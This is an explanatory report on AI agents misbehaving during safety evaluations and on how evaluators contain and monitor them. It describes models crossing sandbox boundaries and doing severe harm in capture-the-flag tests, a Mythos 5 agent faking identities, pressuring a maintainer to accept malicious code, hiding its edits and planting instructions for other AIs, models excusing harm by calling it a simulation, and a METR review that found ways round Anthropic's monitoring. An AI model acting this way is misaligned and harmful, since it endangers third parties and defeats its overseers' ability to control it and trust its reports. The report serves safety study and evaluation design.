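Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to compare models rather than to test guardrails. A language model acting as an automated auditor creates the situation and simulates the tools and people that the agent deals with. In the capture-the-flag version, the only solution lies outside the stated scope. Severe harm includes planting a malicious package, faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The sandbox version uses software engineering, data and system operations tasks that can't be completed without probing or crossing the sandbox's boundary.

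| Model | Runs with severe harm, capture the flag | Runs with an attempt to cross the boundary, sandbox tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasizes, but in the capture-the-flag version they do no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The sandbox tasks show a clearer improvement with newer models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape in those tasks, although its figures show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross a sandbox boundary, yet it did severe harm in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. A low rate in one kind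 of sandbox is evidently not enough to predict a low rate in another.

The sandbox results also cast some doubt on Anthropic's view that the behavior in the incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to attack anything. None of the sandbox tasks was a hacking exercise, yet Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in more than half of them. Some milder cases involved real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were far less severe than the break-ins.

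Another scenario imitated the attack on Hugging Face, with the technical steps kept simple to test willingness more than skill. It included a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of the eight models in the table carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 carried it out in 38% of runs after Anthropic had deliberately trained it in environments that encourage reward hacking. This supports the idea that such training contributed to OpenAI's incident, but the scenario is too simplified to show that a group of ordinary Claude agents would have refused to join the original attack.

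Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates literally. The auditor actively tries to get the model to misbehave, which a fixed environment wouldn't do. Nobody knows how often an agent in production faces an impossible task with unclear permissions, either. The six runs in the July incidents amount to about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed, and Irregular puts the frequency at below one in 10,000 advanced simulations. These figures are compatible with an 82% rate in the replication, because the replication puts every run into the rare situation that causes trouble. A forecast for production needs both numbers:

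$$\text{harm rate} = \text{share of tasks with such a situation} \times \text{harm rate in that situation}.$$

If one task in 10,000 had conditions like those in the replication, and Mythos 5 behaved the same way there, it would do severe harm in about eight of every 100,000 tasks. The replications estimate only how often the model does severe harm under such conditions, so the one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption.

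The other, more fundamental caveat is that in every capture-the-flag run where a model did severe harm, it had written that the situation was at least partly fake. Mythos 5 called everything simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The runs were in fact simulated, and if the auditor's messages read like a language model's writing, the agent may have had good reason to think so and harmed nobody. Its behavior in the test would then reveal little about how it treats real people.

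This explanation is much less reassuring for Mythos 5 because, in the original incident, the model published a malicious package on the real internet while writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic has no comparable record for Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. In the closest test, Anthropic gave both models recordings of the incidents, which contain genuine evidence of the real internet, and had them choose the next step. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time. At the point where the internal research model began to attack its neighbors, Opus 5 almost always proceeded. Each test covered a single turn and began with another model's actions. The original model had also gone wrong in every recording, which favors any other model in the comparison. A fairer test would include recordings in which the newer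 models went wrong too.

Permissive sandboxes may also have encouraged models to assume they were in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects this biases its models toward believing they are in one when uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive with the excuse that nothing was real. In one case it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card because "it's a sandbox anyway". Such behavior became less common during training, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently. Anthropic hasn't found a single root cause.

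Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It released the version trained without those tasks, which employees found much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. Its tests at the time did not include a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. The company has since added one to its pre-release testing.

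## How much access evaluators grant: the UK AISI tests and the rules since

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its test agents internet access, whereas the machines in Anthropic's four incidents were online by mistake. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to approximate the conditions of a real attack. Some of the agents then targeted real people and organizations. Evaluators and developers have since had to reconsider how permissive a test needs to be.

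### The July tests

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks, with a new one. It tested seven models in a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the internet connection let agents download tools, and the classifiers were off because AISI wanted to measure the models' maximum capability. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs within an hour.

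AISI later found 19 actions outside the test's scope across 10 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

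Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models stayed in scope in all 44 of theirs. The runs weren't independent, so these rates are less informative than they look. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that the Sol agent used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. An open internet connection can therefore make a test's statistics less reliable, as well as weaken its containment, by letting separate runs influence each other.

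The test's design contributed to the misconduct. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. An explicit prohibition might have helped AISI. One stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's reruns, though Mythos 5 often ignored such reminders after a few turns.

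AISI stresses that the models aren't commercially available in the configurations it tested. This is only partly reassuring, because a small number of vetted partners can use Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 release. If one of these partners gave an agent a hard security task and an open connection, the setup would be much like AISI's.

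### Three answers to how permissive a test should be

AISI removed a guardrail (the classifiers) and loosened containment (the network restrictions) in the same test. Evaluators can make these choices separately, and an argument for one doesn't necessarily support the other.

Some tests remove the safeguards to find the most the model can do. The best argument for this, as in OpenAI's tests, is that an attacker may get past the safeguards. The developer may also lift them for certain customers. The main objections are that few people can use the system being scored and that running the test can put outsiders at risk. The score may also understate what the model can do, because better prompts, tools or a larger budget might raise it.

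Tests that match production instead measure the system that users and bystanders will encounter, which is the right one to test if a developer wants to know how much harm a product will do next month. But a good result, like the Therac-20's record, is weak evidence about the model without its guardrails. The result also goes out of date whenever the guardrails change. For example, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 describes safeguards that block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's but allow some vulnerability discovery.

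An evaluator can also test the agent with and without guardrails, keeping everything else the same, and report the results separately so that nobody has to guess one from the other. This costs more, and the test without guardrails is as dangerous as before. Partial failures, such as a classifier missing one style of attack, are probably more common than losing every guardrail at once, and even two good measurements provide little information about them.

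Running both still seems best for models that could do serious damage, since a developer needs the first number to design safeguards and the second to decide on a release. The danger can be reduced, because a test of hacking ability seldom requires access to strangers' accounts, even with the classifiers off. AISI wanted its agents to download tools, but it could have supplied copies of common tools inside the sandbox instead. That would have made the test less realistic, because a human attacker can look things up and try to deceive people.

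### One model with and without its safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are well suited to such a comparison because they have the same weights. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects. On most interfaces, requests that the classifiers flag go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

For cyber tests, however, the system card gives scores only with safeguards off. Anthropic didn't report Fable 5's own scores because the classifiers fired consistently on all of these tests. It concluded that Fable 5 would perform almost identically to Opus 4.8. On that reasoning, the effect of the safeguards is the gap between these two columns:

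| Cyber test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average milestones reached, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets the model could crash | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a more serious result | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: known vulnerabilities reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The gap varies so much between benchmarks that no single figure for "cyber" can sum up the safeguards' effect. The gap is nearly half of Mythos 5's score on ExploitBench, which follows an attack from a first crash to full control, but less than six percentage points on CyberGym.

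ExploitBench offers the best check on Anthropic's inference. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. If the flagged attempts scored the same as Opus 4.8 and the other three the same as Mythos 5, the average would be

$$\frac{407 \times 5.56 + 3 \times 10.75}{410} \approx 5.60.$$

The true figure could be higher, because the safeguards flagged an attempt only after 27 turns on average, and Opus 4.8 might build on useful work the stronger model had already done. It could also be lower, because Opus 4.8 scored 5.56 with all safeguards off. Anthropic directs people doing legitimate security work to a verification program for that model, which suggests that ordinary users face more restrictions. Someone would have to run the guarded system to find out, as with the retry gates in *AGENT-RISK*.

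The card also shows that a measured ceiling can shift with the test setup. The test software sent Mythos 5 a single prompt to keep trying each time it stopped early, and its ExploitBench average rose slightly, from 10.44 to 10.75.

Outside tests of Fable 5 show that a production score depends on what "production" means. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI scored the model in two ways, both with safeguards on. One passed refused questions to Opus 4.8, and the other counted refusals as failures:

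| | Refusals passed to Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

If Fable 5's own answers were the same under both methods, it must have refused at least 37.6% of the science questions. The overall index barely changed, because an average over many subjects can show almost none of a guardrail's effect when the guardrail acts in only a few. Both science scores are valid production scores because the fallback was optional in these tests, so an evaluator who reports only one has to say which product it describes.

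### Rules for evaluators

In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it said it also follows. The practices allow the classifiers to stay off, and mainly tighten containment and add a monitor for actions outside the test's scope.

By default, the test runs in a sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model. The partner checks this before every evaluation. Beforehand, the partner also has the model itself look for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants these trials to be extensive because evaluations can involve thousands of runs. Suppose that one run in 1,000 would find a certain flaw. The chance that $n$ trials reveal it is

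$$1 - 0.999^{n},$$

which is about 5% for 50 trials and 95% for 3,000. A short check would probably miss a flaw that the evaluation itself was almost certain to find.

Partners must also confirm that each task has a solution, and AISI has added similar checks.

Every prompt must state the targets, permitted actions and network limits. It must phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access." The second sentence was false in the Claude incidents, whereas an instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured.

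Finally, a monitor that has been given the test's scope must track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic while the test runs. If the agent goes out of bounds, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. Evaluators then have to decide how to score that run. Counting it as a failure could understate the model's capability, while discarding it could make the average score too high or too low.

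When a test needs the internet, Anthropic and its partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt out-of-scope actions. AISI now requires a positive justification for internet access. It is also adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, introducing live monitoring, and planning to have METR review the incident. OpenAI promised in August to review how it handles partners' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Better agreements may also be needed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* quotes an unnamed source who said the companies involved hadn't fully agreed on test procedures, so each side had its own expectations about internet-enabled tests.

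These rules would probably have prevented most of what happened in July. But if every test stated the limits, evaluators would miss assumptions like Opus 4.7's about what it may attack. Some tests with unstated limits are worth keeping, but only where the people and websites are simulated.

In October, Anthropic disclosed several kinds of unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. Besides the form submissions and access workarounds mentioned earlier, it described Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has further restricted its own tests by cutting live web access for internal evaluations.

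This gives up more realism in tests of ordinary web tasks than in hacking exercises, because the product works on the live web. Unlike a saved copy of a page, a simulated site can respond when an agent submits a form, and the evaluator can count how often the agent submits a form it shouldn't without affecting anyone. The count is a good guide to production only if the agent treats the simulated site as it would a real one.

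Laws and official codes are also beginning to require outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators conduct model evaluations. More relevant to permissiveness is the code's requirement, which CSET pointed out, to consider a model's affordances. Internet access is an affordance, so a provider that tests a model with it and ships the product without it has to consider that difference. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess both the potential for catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of measures against them. Separate tests with safeguards off and on fit that wording well, because the first shows what a model could do and the second shows how well the safeguards work.

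### Assessment inside a developer

Outside evaluators usually test a model over a remote connection. They can measure what it does in their own sandbox, but they can't check whether the developer's monitors and permissions work as described. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices, so they could examine live systems, read internal documents and question staff.

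In the first such assessment, in March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Changing one setting caused an agent's traffic to be misclassified, which made it much less likely to be monitored. The system also missed all the work that agents delegated to subagents. METR considered the classification flaw very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who received only a copy of the monitor could have measured its accuracy without learning how much activity bypassed it.

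The proposal has evaluators check a monitor's coverage, its accuracy, and what happens after it raises a flag. As a rough approximation, these multiply:

$$\text{share stopped} = \text{share monitored} \times \text{share flagged} \times \text{share acted on in time}.$$

If the three factors were 70%, 90% and 80% (invented figures), the system would stop about half of the harmful actions, although a test of the monitor alone would show 90%. At OpenAI, the response to the June alert failed on the last factor.

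The proposal recommends continuous assessments of monitoring, agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Developers could redact sensitive information but not findings they merely dislike. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

Developers may worry about trade secrets and about what evaluators will publish, though the second worry is mostly an unavoidable part of credible scrutiny. The time and money required are harder to dismiss. The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach grew from two planned days on site to six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in model usage. Findings also go out of date quickly because developers keep changing their systems, and the developer still decides what evaluators can access.

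Embedded access is most useful for checking that guardrails run where the developer believes they do. It doesn't replace a controlled test of propensity, because evaluators who watch live agents will mostly see routine work, with few of the impossible tasks and unclear permissions that led to trouble in 2026.

### A claim is as strong as its weakest necessary evidence

*AI Sandboxes* proposes a rule for deciding how much a test supports. The evaluator first writes down the claim about deployment, then lists every kind of evidence whose failure would be enough to invalidate it. The survey defines fifteen kinds, including how fully the test recorded events, whether others can repeat it, and whether its results carry over to the real setting. The evaluator grades each one Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent, and treats unclear evidence as Absent. The lowest grade is the most that the claim can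 receive:

$$\text{support for the claim} \le \min(\text{grades of the necessary evidence}).$$

One of the survey's examples is an agent that completes most of its tasks with websites and software tools in a sandbox. Someone then claims that the agent can safely operate real accounts. Suppose the testers kept complete, repeatable records but didn't try hidden malicious instructions or actions that can't be undone:

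| Necessary evidence | Grade |
|---|---|
| Record of what the agent did | Strong |
| Repeatability | Strong |
| Behavior under attack | Weak |
| Carry-over to real consequences | Weak |
| Proof that permission gates limit the agent on real accounts | Absent |

The claim therefore gets a grade of Absent. Neither ten times as many tasks nor excellent results under attack would change this, because nobody has tested the permission gates. The records do support the narrower claim that the agent can complete these tasks with the sandbox's tools.

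The rule is useful for choosing the next test, but it gives no probability of harm, and according to the survey, a claim can fail even if all its evidence is Strong. Choosing which evidence is necessary also takes judgment. The rule handles overlapping safeguards poorly. If two independent guardrails each block 90% of harmful actions, together they block 99%. The claim may still hold if only one of them fails, in which case neither counts as necessary and the minimum excludes both.

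Adding a guardrail can change the evidence needed to support a claim. Suppose the claim is that the shop's database agent can't delete customers' orders, because its account is read-only. The evaluator has to show that the account is read-only and that the agent can't obtain one that allows deletion. Checking the account's permissions alone would not be enough, since the PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file. Evidence about the model's propensity to delete orders is unnecessary, because the claim would hold even if the agent tried on every run.
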